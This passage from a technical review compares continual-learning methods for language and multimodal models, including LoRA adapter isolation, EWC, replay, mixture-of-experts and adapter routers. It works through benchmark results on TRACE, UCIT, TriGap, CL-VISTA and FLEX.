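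O-LoRA did poorly on MedCL partly because it learned the tasks less well to begin with. Its average score just after training on each task was 0.576, the lowest of any method, while the replay version reached 0.662. O-LoRA used adapters of rank 32, and every other method used a single adapter of rank 256. This difference may have limited its learning, although on TRACE, with the same ranks, it learned the tasks better than any other method.

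### Why ELLA wins in one study and loses in another

Ning and colleagues measured retention as the share of each task's initial score that remains at the end. On TRACE with Gemma, EWC retained 0.896 and ELLA only 0.728. ELLA trains a new LoRA update for each task but does not isolate the tasks, so this result is not evidence against parameter isolation. ELLA multiplies each entry of the new update by the matching entry in the sum of all past updates, and penalises the squares of the products. This discourages large changes to weights that earlier tasks changed a lot. All the updates remain active on every input, so Ning and colleagues reasonably class ELLA as regularisation.

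The result still conflicts with ELLA's own paper. On T5-Large, Das Biswas and colleagues report averages of 79.9 for ELLA and 47.9 for EWC on a short benchmark of text classification, and 73.6 and 44.8 on Long Sequence.

Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Ning and colleagues chose EWC's penalty strength on validation data, then used the same value for ELLA after rescaling ELLA's importance scores to match EWC's. That value may suit ELLA poorly, and ELLA's results varied more between seeds than those of any other method. Adapter size may also have lowered ELLA's scores. In tests by Das Biswas and colleagues, ELLA did best at rank 8 and scored almost three points lower at rank 16, whereas Ning and colleagues used rank 256.

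The comparisons also use different base models and differ in how much forgetting there is to prevent. After sequential fine-tuning on SuperNI, T5-Large scored an average of 7.9 and had forgotten 47.8 points. On TRACE, without any protection, Gemma retained 69% of what it had learned and Llama retained 92%. When a model forgets little, the methods have less room to differ. EWC trailed O-LoRA by 17 points in *Beyond Static Models*, but by only 4 on TRACE with Llama.

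The task sequences also differ. Ning and colleagues ran both methods on TRACE, but Das Biswas and colleagues give no EWC result for it, so neither study directly repeats the other. The T5-Large papers each average results over at least two task orders on their main benchmarks, while TRACE has one fixed order.

The choice of metric can reverse a ranking. On TRACE with Llama, EWC retained 97.3% of each task's initial score on average, and O-LoRA retained 95.6%. But O-LoRA had the higher final average, 0.602 against 0.564, because it had initially learned the tasks better.

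Despite these differences, O-LoRA had a higher final average than EWC in every T5-Large comparison and in all three settings that Ning and colleagues tested. Partial isolation therefore probably beats EWC on these benchmarks, but it is much less clear whether it beats replay.

### CaLLM, in batches and in a stream

*CaLLM*, by Celik, Vettoruzzo and Vanschoren, uses TRACE and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to test a system that can isolate tasks completely. The router passes a sample of prompts through the frozen base model, averages the internal vectors and compares the result with a stored average for each adapter. If an adapter's average is close enough, the system reuses that adapter. Otherwise it creates a new one, or overwrites the least-used adapter if the pool is full.

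CaLLM gave each task its own adapter when tasks arrived one at a time and the pool had room for eight adapters. Its backward transfer was 0.01, so on average it lost no performance on earlier tasks, while EWC lost 0.10 and replay lost 0.18. Its final average was 0.41, compared with 0.26 for EWC and 0.15 for both replay and O-LoRA. The router chose one adapter for each task's whole test set, which is easier than choosing one for each question.

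The baselines in this comparison seem too weak to support strong conclusions about their families of methods. The untrained base model averaged 0.29, more than any of the three baselines. O-LoRA scored 0.00 on multiple-choice science questions, where guessing should do better, so the model had probably stopped giving answers in the expected format. Ning and colleagues measured 0.924 for O-LoRA on the same task with a smaller Gemma model.

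The replay results are also questionable, since they differ between studies. In Ning and colleagues' study, replaying 2% of the old examples, at most 700 in total, raised the TRACE average from 0.379 to 0.534. In *CaLLM*, a replay buffer of 1,000 examples did not improve on sequential fine-tuning, which averaged 0.16. Celik and colleagues did search for better learning rates and training lengths for replay and EWC, but the scores changed little.

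The closest competitor was TreeLoRA, which organises adapters in a tree according to how similar their tasks' gradients are. The paper reports an average of 0.39 for TreeLoRA, lower than CaLLM's. But the scores for the eight tasks, on the paper's scale, average 0.43 for TreeLoRA and 0.41 for CaLLM, which would reverse their order. TreeLoRA was far better at arithmetic, and CaLLM was better at code, finance and science questions.

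Backward transfer fell as the pool shrank and tasks had to share adapters. With six adapters, the two arithmetic tasks shared one, and the drop was slight. With four, unrelated tasks shared adapters, and backward transfer fell to −0.19. With two, it fell to −0.25.

The result was different when the data arrived as a stream. Celik and colleagues mixed the eight tasks into 500 chunks of 40 examples each, and tested the system on each chunk before training on it. A pool of four adapters did best, with a running average of 0.42, compared with 0.39 for eight adapters and 0.38 for six. They attribute this to a kind of built-in replay, in which training alternates between related tasks that share an adapter.

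The amount of data per adapter may also matter, since the stream's 20,000 examples amount to 2,500 for each of eight adapters but 5,000 for each of four. The running average includes scores from early in the stream, so it reflects fast learning as well as retention. Each pool size had only one run, and a gap of 0.03 could easily be chance. Still, sharing seems less harmful when old tasks keep coming back.

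### Which comparisons include all three families

Three of the language-model studies test EWC, replay of stored examples and O-LoRA. The table puts their final averages on a scale from 0 to 1. Lu's study has no EWC or replay baseline, and neither *Beyond Static Models* nor Rahimi Azghan and colleagues include replay of stored examples.

| Study | Benchmark and model | EWC | Replay | O-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
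| Das Biswas and colleagues | Long Sequence, T5-Large | 0.448 | 0.736 | 0.653 |
| Ning and colleagues | TRACE, Gemma 2 9B | 0.524 | 0.542 | 0.627 |
| *CaLLM* | TRACE, Gemma 3 12B | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

A different method performed best in each study. The third study is the least reliable, for the reasons above, but the first two also disagree about replay and O-LoRA. The benchmark alone does not explain their disagreement, because Das Biswas and colleagues also ran both methods on TRACE, and replay did better there too (0.340 to 0.231). Their model was much smaller than Gemma 2, and O-LoRA may work better on larger models.

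None of the three comparisons gives every family of methods the same memory, which De Lange and colleagues tried to do for images. Das Biswas and colleagues trained the same number of weights per task for replay and O-LoRA, but O-LoRA stored 31 MB of old adapters, while replay stored 2% of the old data. CaLLM needs only about 0.5% more training computation than sequential fine-tuning, for its router, but it stores up to eight adapters.

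Ning and colleagues measured training time and storage but did not equalise them across methods. A training step took about 1.8 seconds with either EWC or O-LoRA. EWC stored 6.5 GB per task and O-LoRA stored 0.45 GB, so O-LoRA's lead over EWC in that study did not come from using more storage.

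## Comparisons on multimodal models

Tasks that involve images can differ from each other more than text tasks do. For example, a pathology slide and a bar chart have little in common, even if the questions about them use the same words. Separate adapters should therefore, in principle, help more with image tasks than with text tasks.

Most of the comparisons use LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has three parts. A vision encoder turns an image into vectors, and a small network called the projector converts these into input for a language model. The language model, which has 7 billion parameters, then writes an answer from this input and the question. Instruction tuning trains such a model on examples, each with an image, an instruction and a correct answer. Continual instruction tuning does this for one dataset after another.

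Researchers mainly use three task sequences. CoIN has eight tasks, such as answering science questions, reading text in photographs and locating the object that a phrase describes. *MLLM-CL* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that some of CoIN's datasets were already in LLaVA's training data, so a good score may not show that the model has learned anything new. UCIT has six tasks chosen to reduce this overlap, including recognising objects in artworks, answering questions about figures in academic papers and doing arithmetic about simple scenes. The third sequence, TriGap, was introduced in *SAME* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) and consists of ten datasets that were not in LLaVA's training data. Its subjects include medical images, scanned documents, molecules and flooded streets, and the answers range from single letters to chemical formulas.

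### How the methods divide their weights

*PRISM* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) puts nine methods and baselines into one codebase. Several of them train more than one adapter, but only some of those tie each adapter to a single task.

MoELoRA has a pool of LoRA experts, which a router blends for each input. Every task trains the same experts and router.

HiDe-LLaVA trains one adapter per task. At test time it compares the image and the question with stored averages for each task and picks the closest task. It uses only that task's adapter in the language model's last block, but adds up every task's adapter in all the earlier blocks.

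DISCO also trains one adapter per task and stores averages for comparison, but it weights the adapters by similarity wherever it applies them. PRISM's version divides the similarities by a temperature of 0.05, which makes the weights very uneven. Under the usual exponential formula, an adapter whose similarity is 0.1 higher gets e² ≈ 7.4 times as much weight.

Zhao and colleagues proposed MR-LoRA, which PRISM does not include. The method trains a new adapter for each task and loads only one at test time. The model itself selects the adapter, using an extra LoRA adapter trained on 20 stored image-question pairs per task. The prompt describes what each adapter is good at, and the model outputs the letter of the one to load.

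SAME returns to a shared pool of experts but limits how much the pool can change. Xie and colleagues found that MoELoRA's router gradually sends inputs from old tasks to different experts. When they retrained only the router on the first task's data, accuracy did not fully recover, so later tasks must have overwritten the experts too.

To protect the experts, SAME keeps a summary of the inputs it has seen. If C is the average of xxᵀ over old inputs x, then a change ΔW to an expert alters its output on those inputs by an average squared amount of

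trace(ΔW C ΔWᵀ).

SAME multiplies each expert's gradient by an approximate inverse of C, which shrinks the changes that would most affect the expert's outputs on old inputs. If old inputs have a mean square of 4 in one direction and 1 in another, a step in the first direction becomes a quarter as large relative to a step in the second. O-LoRA's penalty doesn't take old inputs into account. SAME also adjusts the router's updates, and during each task it temporarily freezes experts that were important for earlier tasks but contribute little to the current one.

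| Method | What a new task trains | What runs at test time |
|---|---|---|
| MoELoRA | The shared pool and its router | A weighted blend of experts |
| SAME | The shared pool, with limits on changes | The experts that the router ranks highest |
| HiDe-LLaVA | Its own adapter | One adapter in the last block, the sum of all adapters elsewhere |
| DISCO | Its own adapter | A blend weighted by similarity |
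| MR-LoRA | Its own adapter, then the router | One adapter |

Only MR-LoRA isolates old tasks fully, and only when its router makes the right choice.

### Results from one codebase

The table gives the final averages that Tang and colleagues measured on LLaVA-1.5-7B. ModalPrompt learns a soft prompt of ten vectors for each task and loads the prompt that best matches the input.

| Method | UCIT | TriGap |
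|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 32.3 | 21.6 |
| Sequential LoRA | 37.9 | 37.2 |
| Replay with one LoRA adapter | 61.2 | 39.1 |
| MoELoRA | 60.8 | 44.5 |
| HiDe-LLaVA | 60.1 | 32.5 |
| ModalPrompt | 67.9 | 40.2 |
| DISCO | 69.5 | 46.5 |
| SAME | 73.1 | 46.5 |

DISCO beat replay by about eight points on both benchmarks, but the replay buffer held only 180 examples in total, or about 0.1% of the earlier UCIT data. Replay still raised the UCIT average by 23 points over sequential LoRA. It gained only two points on TriGap, where the 180 examples had to cover nine earlier tasks. Replay might have done much better with a buffer of a more usual size, so these results are weak evidence of its limits.

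HiDe-LLaVA trains a separate adapter for each task, yet it scored 4.7 points below sequential LoRA on TriGap, probably because it adds all the adapters together in every block except the last. Its score on the final task, arithmetic about simple scenes, supports this explanation. No later training could have damaged performance on that task, but HiDe-LLaVA scored only 23.0, compared with 60.3 for sequential LoRA and 20.4 for the untrained model. The nine older adapters seem to have masked most of what the tenth had learned.

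DISCO, which gives poorly matching adapters little weight, scored 55.9 on the same task. On UCIT, HiDe-LLaVA added up only six adapters, and its much better scores on early tasks outweighed the damage. It scored 87.6 on the first task, object recognition in artworks, where sequential LoRA had fallen to 29.3. Tang and colleagues did not try HiDe-LLaVA with a single adapter in every block, which would have tested the explanation directly.

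SAME leads on UCIT, but it is better described as regularisation applied to a shared pool of experts than as strict isolation, although Tang and colleagues group it with the methods that use isolation or routing. None of its experts belongs to one task, and any expert that it freezes becomes trainable again later. On CoIN, Xie and colleagues started from MoELoRA's average of 50.6 and added SAME's parts one at a time. Steadying the router raised the average to 61.3, limiting changes to the experts raised it to 65.9, and temporary freezing raised it to 66.8. Freezing, the part that resembles isolation, therefore added less than one point of a 16-point gain, at least when added last.

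SAME and DISCO were level on TriGap. Sharing may help less when tasks have less in common, but the adapters were also smaller there. PRISM's total rank was 96 for the six UCIT tasks and 80 for the ten TriGap tasks, or 16 and 8 per task if divided equally. Tang and colleagues note that the number of weights per task strongly affects TriGap scores.

The methods share a codebase, but some experimental conditions differ. Sequential LoRA, replay and HiDe-LLaVA adapt the attention and feed-forward layers, while MoELoRA, DISCO and SAME adapt only the feed-forward layers. Batch sizes also differ, and ModalPrompt is trained for four passes through the data instead of one.

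The *SAME* paper is not an independent check on PRISM's results, because all four PRISM authors also co-wrote it. Its replay row for TriGap has the same ten scores and average (39.08) as PRISM's, so the two tables almost certainly report one run. On UCIT, however, the *SAME* paper reports 67.1 for its own method and 64.2 for HiDe-LLaVA, a gap of about 3 points, while the PRISM paper reports 73.1 and 60.1, a gap of 13.

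### Correct answers in the wrong format

Some of the forgetting in these benchmarks affects the form of an answer rather than its content. On CoIN, MoELoRA's score on multiple-choice science questions fell sharply after it trained on reading text in photographs. The science test requires a capital letter such as "A", but answers in the new dataset are mostly in lower case, and the model had started to reply "a". Xie and colleagues put the rate of this error at 70.6%. After the next task, whose labels often begin with capitals, the science score rose again without any new science training.

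In another task order, MoELoRA ended with a score of zero on the science questions, again largely because it answered in lower case. Its average ranged from 47.2 to 54.3 across three task orders, while SAME's stayed within 0.2 points of 67. A method that preserves answer formats can therefore gain a large lead without preserving much more knowledge. Preserving formats is still useful when software depends on them, but its effect on the scores makes them a poor measure of lost skill.

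### EWC and sequential LoRA

PRISM includes no regularisation method outside the shared-pool designs. *CART* (Zhang, Hu and Zhou, 2026) reports results for EWC and O-LoRA on the same base model.

| Method | CoIN | UCIT |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential LoRA | 29.1 | 61.2 |
| EWC | 49.0 | 50.2 |
| O-LoRA | 60.8 | 64.3 |
| HiDe-LLaVA | 62.8 | 62.3 |
| SAME | 66.8 | 73.1 |
| CART | 72.9 | 75.7 |

EWC beat sequential LoRA by 20 points on CoIN but lost to it by 11 on UCIT. On UCIT it scored lower even on the first task (39.1 against 58.0), which its penalty was meant to protect while the model trained on later tasks. As in *Beyond Static Models*, poor tuning seems more likely to explain this than a general failure of regularisation. O-LoRA beat EWC on both benchmarks, which fits the results on language models.

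The baseline also makes the results hard to compare. Sequential LoRA averages 61.2 on UCIT in CART but 37.9 in PRISM, a larger difference than most of the gaps between methods. DISCO's 69.5 is 8 points above CART's baseline and 32 points above PRISM's. Adapter size may be part of the reason. PRISM used rank 96 for sequential LoRA, while CART's adapters have rank 16. If CART's baseline also used rank 16, the smaller adapter may have forgotten less, as Marchetta and colleagues found in their simplified network.

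### When the projector keeps training

Zhang and colleagues also show that isolation can fail even with the correct adapter. They gave each UCIT task its own LoRA adapter in the language model and always loaded the right one, but trained one shared projector on all the tasks. Scores on earlier tasks still fell because each adapter had learned to work with the projector as it was at the time, and training on later tasks changed the projector's output vectors.

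Freezing the projector prevents this, but the model then learned the new tasks less well. To test the cause, Zhang and colleagues kept the final projector and retrained each task's adapter on its original data. Several tasks recovered much of what they had lost, so a good part of the forgetting came from old adapters no longer matching the new projector. The guarantee of isolation holds only if the projector is frozen along with the base model. It is unclear how far projector changes affect PRISM's results, because its settings list the projector as frozen for sequential LoRA but also give it a learning rate.

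CART stores a copy of the projector with each task's adapter. It scores how well an input matches each task, using bell-shaped distributions much like Latent-LoRA's, and blends the projectors and the adapters separately. To favour pairs that were trained together, it multiplies each projector's score by e^(2q), where q is the current weight of its partner adapter, and then does the same for the adapters. If the medical adapter has a weight of 0.9 and the chart adapter 0.1, the medical projector's score rises relative to the chart projector's by a factor of e^1.6, or about five.

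To limit storage, CART keeps at most five pairs and merges the two most similar when it exceeds that number. UCIT has six tasks, so only two have to share a pair. Over five random seeds, CART averaged 75.6, SAME 72.6 and DISCO 69.0, with standard deviations below half a point. Mostly separate weights can therefore beat SAME's shared pool on UCIT.

Choosing the best projector and the best adapter independently, with no blending, lowered CART's score to 68.3. This does not count against strict isolation, because independent choices can combine a projector from one task with an adapter from another. Zhang and colleagues did not test choosing both from the same task.

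### New domains and new abilities

Zhao and colleagues built two further task sequences for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first adds five domains in turn: satellite images, medicine, driving, science and finance. Its training and test examples come from the same datasets. The second adds four abilities: reading text, mathematics and logic, visual perception, and using graphical interfaces. For each ability, the training and test examples come from different datasets. This is closer to real use, where people rarely ask questions drawn from the training set.

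The table gives mean final task scores. In the columns marked "stored", each method has some old examples to replay. MR-LoRA uses them only to train the router.

| Method | Domains | Domains, stored | Abilities | Abilities, stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 34.9 | – | 35.7 | – |
| Sequential LoRA | 28.5 | 29.8 | 23.8 | 20.5 |
| MoELoRA | 25.0 | 32.4 | 20.7 | 20.9 |
| HiDe-LLaVA | 43.9 | 55.7 | 35.2 | 32.4 |
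| O-LoRA | 48.3 | 59.4 | 32.3 | 36.3 |
| ModalPrompt | 50.4 | 48.4 | 37.1 | 34.4 |
| MR-LoRA | – | 67.3 | – | 39.9 |

MR-LoRA beat the next-best method by eight points on domains. It used adapters of rank 128 but still averaged 65.3 with adapters of rank 8, so adapter size does not explain the lead. Adding replay raised O-LoRA's score by 11 points and HiDe-LLaVA's by 12, which suggests that partial isolation and stored examples can work well together.

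MR-LoRA finished 32 points above the untrained model on domains but only 4 points above it on abilities. Most of the other methods left the model worse at the four abilities than it was before training. Preventing interference cannot help much if the training itself transfers poorly to new datasets.

Zhao and colleagues also found evidence for starting each adapter from scratch. A model already trained on driving learned science less well than a model with a fresh adapter, and longer training did not close the gap. By contrast, Zeng and colleagues found that copying the previous adapter helped greatly in text classification, but their method added all the adapters together and their tasks were much more alike.

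MR-LoRA's router chose the text-reading adapter for only half of the text-reading questions. The system still scored 35.0, the same as when it used that adapter for every question. The adapters for mathematics and graphical interfaces had also learned to read text, so choosing the wrong adapter had almost no effect on the score.

### General ability after training on video

*CL-VISTA* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten methods on models that answer questions about videos. Earlier video benchmarks split one dataset by question type, and a pretrained model hardly forgot anything when trained on them with sequential LoRA. The new benchmark has eight tasks from different sources, including counting, traffic, films, sports and reasoning about events. A language model grades the answers, so a change in answer format should matter less than it does on CoIN.

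After the last task, they also tested each model on five general video benchmarks that shared no data with the training tasks. The table gives results for Video-LLaVA, a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Final average, eight tasks | Backward transfer | General video tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 40.3 | – | 32.7 |
| All tasks at once | 77.9 | – | 42.6 |
| Sequential LoRA | 68.6 | −11.1 | 43.9 |
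| Replay | 71.0 | −8.2 | 44.7 |
| MoELoRA | 67.3 | −10.4 | 42.2 |
| RegLoRA | 54.0 | −25.4 | 38.7 |
| O-LoRA | 53.5 | −17.1 | 24.8 |
| HiDe-LLaVA | 54.4 | −13.9 | 27.4 |
| DISCO | 77.4 | −0.9 | 37.9 |
| MR-LoRA | 79.0 | 0.0 | 39.0 |

Separate adapters with selective routing performed much better than replay on the eight tasks. MR-LoRA had no average forgetting and matched the score of 78.9 achieved by training a separate model for each task. Replay with 100 stored examples per task recovered only a little of the performance that sequential LoRA lost.

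On the general tests, however, sequential LoRA beat MR-LoRA by 4.9 points and DISCO by 6.0. Both methods scored above the untrained model, so they did not damage its original ability, but they gained less from the training than a shared adapter did. Guo and colleagues suggest that the methods specialise too narrowly. A shared adapter can combine what it learns from all eight tasks, while MR-LoRA answers an unfamiliar question with an adapter trained on only one of them.

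About two-thirds of MR-LoRA's deficit against sequential LoRA comes from a single benchmark, NExTQA, which tests reasoning about events. Without NExTQA, MR-LoRA and DISCO each trail sequential LoRA by only 2.2 points. The final training task also involved reasoning about events, which may have given sequential LoRA an advantage, though training on all the tasks at once helped on NExTQA too.

A system with separate adapters could also switch them off for unfamiliar inputs, which restores the base model exactly. This protects general ability but does not improve it. With its adapters off, the system would have scored 32.7 on these tests, lower than MR-LoRA scored with its adapters on.

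O-LoRA and HiDe-LLaVA, which both add up adapters from different tasks, scored below the untrained model on the general tests. HiDe-LLaVA also scored only 51.3 on the last training task, against 86.9 for sequential LoRA, the same pattern as on TriGap. RegLoRA, a regularisation method, caused more forgetting than sequential LoRA. Guo and colleagues used the settings from each method's original paper, some of which may not suit video.

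### Teaching new skills with shared weights

The general tests in *CL-VISTA* measure whether the effects of training on new tasks spread to other questions. In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) started from stronger models and asked how much existing ability the models would lose. They taught LLaVA-OneVision five skills in sequence: identifying birds, counting objects, answering medical questions, reading text and telling the time from clocks. They then tested it on eight general benchmarks, where it had averaged 76.4 before the training.

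None of their methods keeps an adapter for each skill. Their LoRA version trains a new adapter each time but merges it into the model and discards it. Their version with experts keeps a frozen copy of the original feed-forward layers beside one trainable copy, which all five skills share. For distillation they use learning without forgetting, which penalises changes in the model's outputs. Weight averaging combines the original and tuned weights as

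W = (1 − β)W_original + βW_tuned.

They tried five values of β and reported results for 0.3, which gave the best balance in their tests, so the results may slightly overstate performance. The table shows the averages after training on the last skill, for a single task order.

| Method | Five new skills | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.9 | 76.4 |
| Train the whole language model | 68.8 | 66.9 |
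| Train the feed-forward layers | 72.0 | 72.8 |
| LoRA, merged after each skill | 60.8 | 72.2 |
| One frozen and one trainable expert | 69.8 | 75.4 |
| Weight averaging | 70.3 | 75.9 |
| Distillation | 71.0 | 75.9 |
| Train only the attention projections | 66.6 | 76.5 |
| Train two of three feed-forward matrices | 73.4 | 76.2 |

Distillation and weight averaging kept nearly all of the model's general ability, and both did better than merged LoRA on the new skills. LoRA was especially poor at telling the time, scoring 33.7 against 67.8 for distillation. A small adapter therefore does not guarantee good learning or good retention once it is merged into the large model's shared weights.

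The method in the last row needs no extra modules or old data. A feed-forward layer in this model has two matrices that detect patterns in the input and a third that writes the result back into the model's running state. Training only the first two gave the best average score on the new skills and lost 0.2 points on the general tests. Zhu and colleagues chose to train only these two because they suspected that changes to the third matrix bias the model towards the answers it was most recently trained on.

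To test this idea, they measured how strongly the model favoured number words when captioning ordinary photographs. The preference grew as they trained the feed-forward layers on counting, and the model began to write captions such as "There are 2 photos in the photo." Across training steps and methods, a stronger preference for number words was associated with a larger drop on the general tests (rank correlation 0.84).

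Training the whole language model on counting lowered the general average from 76.3 to 66.4, but subsequent training on medical questions raised it to 74.3 without any replay of general data. As with the capital letters on CoIN, the model had kept much of the ability it appeared to have lost. A frozen adapter would avoid such swings on its own task because later training would not change it, but the study did not test one.

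The selective method was less effective on another base model, LLaVA-NeXT. Training the two feed-forward matrices lowered its scores on the general tests by 8.7 points, compared with 35.9 for training the whole language model.

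## Tests of how well the right adapter is chosen

Choosing the wrong adapter for half of the text-reading questions cost MR-LoRA nothing, but on other benchmarks a wrong choice ruins the answer.

### How routers score an input

Most routers in adapter systems use features, the vectors that a frozen pretrained encoder computes for an image or a prompt, to choose an adapter. An input's features never change because the encoder is frozen. Yi, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of choosing an adapter from features in *Beyond Routing Saturation*.

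The simplest router stores averages. After training on task k, the system averages the features of the task's images and those of its prompts, and keeps the two results, μ_k and ν_k. A new input with image features v and text features q gets the score

s_k = w · sim(v, μ_k) + (1 − w) · sim(q, ν_k),

where sim is cosine similarity and w sets how much the image counts. The system then loads the adapter with the highest score, or blends all the adapters with weights proportional to e^(τs_k). With τ = 28, the value in several of these tests, an adapter whose score is 0.1 higher gets about 16 times as much weight.

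A single average describes a varied task badly. If half of a task's images are photographs and half line drawings, the average may resemble neither. One variant therefore sorts each task's features into as many as 100 clusters, stores the centre of each, and scores the task by the centre nearest to the input.

A density model also stores how widely the features spread. Suppose a task's features have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another. An input 1 unit from the average is ordinary in the first direction but unusual in the second. ContLoRA, the image system of Heidari and colleagues, keeps an average for each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes, much like Latent-LoRA's router. PROTEUS, which uses the frozen summaries of Le and colleagues, keeps separate clusters for each adapter.

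Another design uses reconstruction error. For each task, the system trains an autoencoder, a small network that compresses its input (here to 128 numbers) and rebuilds it. An autoencoder usually rebuilds unfamiliar features badly, so the system assigns each input to the task whose autoencoder makes the smallest error. Yi and colleagues took this router from a method called DDAS.

A closed-form classifier treats the tasks as classes and solves for its weights in one step. In the version that Yi and colleagues adapted from a method called RanPAC, a fixed random layer turns the features into a vector h of 1,024 numbers. The system keeps two running sums over all the training examples so far: G, the sum of hhᵀ, and Q, the sum of hyᵀ, where y marks the example's task. The classifier's weights are

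W = (G + cI)⁻¹Q,

where c is a small constant. Sums don't depend on the order of their terms, so W is exactly what the system would get from all the tasks' data at once, although it keeps no old examples.

The last design is a learned gate, a small network that gradient descent trains along with the adapter.

| Router | What it stores | What later tasks change |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest average or cluster | One or more vectors per task | Nothing |
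| Density model, separate for each task | Clusters and their spreads | Nothing |
| Density model, shared covariance | Class averages and one covariance matrix | The covariance matrix |
| Reconstruction error | One autoencoder per task | Nothing |
| Closed-form classifier | Two running sums | The weights, which it recalculates exactly |
| One learned gate per task | One small network per task | Nothing in the old gates, but a new gate may open on old inputs |
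| One learned router for all tasks | A single network | All its weights |

Only the last two can forget as an ordinary network does, but with any of the others, a new adapter can still be wrongly chosen for inputs from old tasks.

### Learned gates and router drift

GainLoRA shows how a learned gate can cause forgetting even though later training never touches the old gates. Liang and Li give each task a gate that averages the prompt's token embeddings and passes the result through a few layers. If the last layer produces the number b, the gate multiplies its adapter by

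a = |2 · sigmoid(b) − 1|,

which is 0 when b is 0 and approaches 1 as b moves away from it. After training on the task, both the gate and the adapter stay frozen.

A new gate trains only on its own task, where it should open, so it doesn't learn to stay closed on older inputs. If it opens on them, the new adapter adds its term to their output. Liang and Li assume no old examples are available, so they store the main directions of the old inputs' features in each layer of the gate. Before training, they remove these directions from the new gate's last layer, which makes b zero for old inputs. During training, they remove the same directions from every update.

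Suppose the features of all old inputs are multiples of (1, 0), while the new task's features are close to (0.6, 0.8). The gate's last layer starts with weights (0, u), and training can change only u. The gate stays closed for old inputs whatever the value of u, because their second feature is 0, but it can open for new ones. Liang and Li acknowledge that such constraints accumulate and may eventually make new tasks harder to learn.

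They tested the protection on T5-Large with one order of the SuperNI tasks, using O-LoRA to train the adapters.

| Version | Final average score | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| O-LoRA, no gates | 26.4 | 19.2 |
| GainLoRA | 47.8 | 2.3 |
| GainLoRA, unprotected start | 35.3 | 17.2 |
| GainLoRA, unprotected updates | 23.0 | 30.3 |
| GainLoRA, neither protected | 26.3 | 26.0 |

The system performed worse with gates whose updates were unprotected than with no gates, though not in every case. On Llama 2 7B, with adapters trained by InfLoRA, which already steers new adapters away from old tasks' gradients, it scored 42.9 without gates, 48.5 with unprotected updates and 51.3 with full protection.

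A router shared by all tasks is more prone to drift. Yin, Dong and colleagues, in *Spectral Mixture-of-Experts for Continual Learning*, call the result "compositional forgetting", in which the experts may retain what they learned but the router no longer combines them correctly. Their router picks four of 32 experts for each input. They protect it much as Liang and Li protect a gate, by removing from each update the directions that past inputs occupied.

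On a sequence of 11 image datasets, removing this protection from the router lowered final accuracy from 86.3% to 84.0%. Removing the protection for the experts, which later tasks also train, lowered it to 79.8%, so drift in the experts reduced accuracy more than drift in the router.

### FLEX and the clues in the prompts

Routing looks almost solved on the usual multimodal benchmarks. Yi and colleagues found that SAME matched inputs to the right adapter 99.76% of the time on UCIT and 96.07% on TriGap. (SAME's pool is shared, but in PRISM's version each task mainly trains one designated expert, so it is possible to count matches.)

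They attribute these rates largely to the prompts. Many datasets have their own answer format, template or special field, so a router can recognise the dataset without using the image. DISCO's router uses only the text, and it had a matching rate above 80% on 17 of the 24 tasks in CoIN, UCIT and TriGap. The sequences are also short, so the router has at most ten adapters to choose from.

Yi and colleagues' own benchmark, FLEX, has 34 tasks: five sets of ImageNet photographs to classify, two captioning datasets, seven multiple-choice datasets and 20 short-answer datasets. Where the original datasets had a closing instruction, such as "Answer the question using a single word or phrase," tasks of the same type share it. Some clues to the task remain, because Yi and colleagues left in anything a task needs, including its answer options.

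They also built PureLoRA, a deliberately simple system with one frozen adapter per task and a nearest-average router that gives images and text equal weight. They then replaced the router in four systems without retraining the adapters. The table shows the best replacement for each system, with scores averaged over the 34 tasks on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| System | Matching, own router | Score, own router | Best replacement | Matching, replacement | Score, replacement | Score, oracle routing |
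|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISCO | 64.0% | 50.3 | DDAS | 80.2% | 54.9 | 60.0 |
| SAME | 75.3% | 50.2 | RanPAC | 86.4% | 54.2 | 58.2 |
| HiDe-LLaVA | 79.7% | 44.4 | RanPAC | 86.3% | 44.7 | 45.3 |
| PureLoRA | 83.8% | 54.6 | RanPAC | 87.7% | 56.1 | 60.0 |

For the first two systems, the replacement closed about half the gap to oracle routing. HiDe-LLaVA hardly changed because in this version it averages all 34 adapters in every block except the last. When Yi and colleagues forced it to use the first adapter in the last block for every UCIT input, matching fell from 99.7% to 16.7%, but the score fell by only 0.2 points.

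DISCO's result also depends on keeping the projector frozen. Training it on every task lowered the score by 3.3 points, with the largest losses on early tasks. Zhang and colleagues had found the same mismatch with CART.

To check that wording was responsible for the easy matching, Yi and colleagues reintroduced wording as a clue by giving each task its own paraphrase of the closing instruction, in both training and testing. For instance, one dataset's prompts ended with "Respond with one word or a short phrase", and another's with "Provide your response using only one word or a short phrase". The paraphrases mean the same thing and don't indicate the subject.

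| Setting | DISCO, shared wording | DISCO, own wording | PureLoRA, shared wording | PureLoRA, own wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 tasks, 10 adapters | 49.7% | 99.3% | 79.4% | 99.7% |
| All 34 tasks, 34 adapters | 64.0% | 86.4% | 83.8% | 91.4% |

A trivial difference in wording was thus enough to bring matching on ten tasks close to 100%. Yi and colleagues blame FLEX's difficulty on both the shared wording and the longer sequence, but by their figures the wording mattered much more. When they kept the shared wording and tested the same first ten tasks with 34 adapters instead of ten, DISCO's matching rate fell from 49.7% to 46.7% and PureLoRA's from 79.4% to 79.0%. The right adapter's share of the blend fell further, by six or seven points.

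The control also matters for real systems. A company whose medical and legal tools use different prompt templates may get accurate routing with little extra effort. A general chatbot can't rely on template differences, because its users write their own prompts.

### What a wrong choice costs

Across all the replacements on FLEX, using the DDAS router in DISCO produced the largest gains in both matching (16.3 points) and score (4.6 points). Dividing the score gain by the matching gain suggests that each newly matched input gained about 28 points. However, that figure also includes the effect of a change in how DISCO blends its adapters, because DDAS raised the right adapter's average share of the blend from 44% to 79%.

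In another test, Yi and colleagues gave DISCO's original router the images as well as the text. Matching rose from 64.0% to 83.9%, but the score rose by only half a point. The right adapter ranked first more often, yet its average share of the blend fell slightly, to 43%. Ranking the right adapter first helps little in a system that blends adapters if the other 33 still supply most of the weight.

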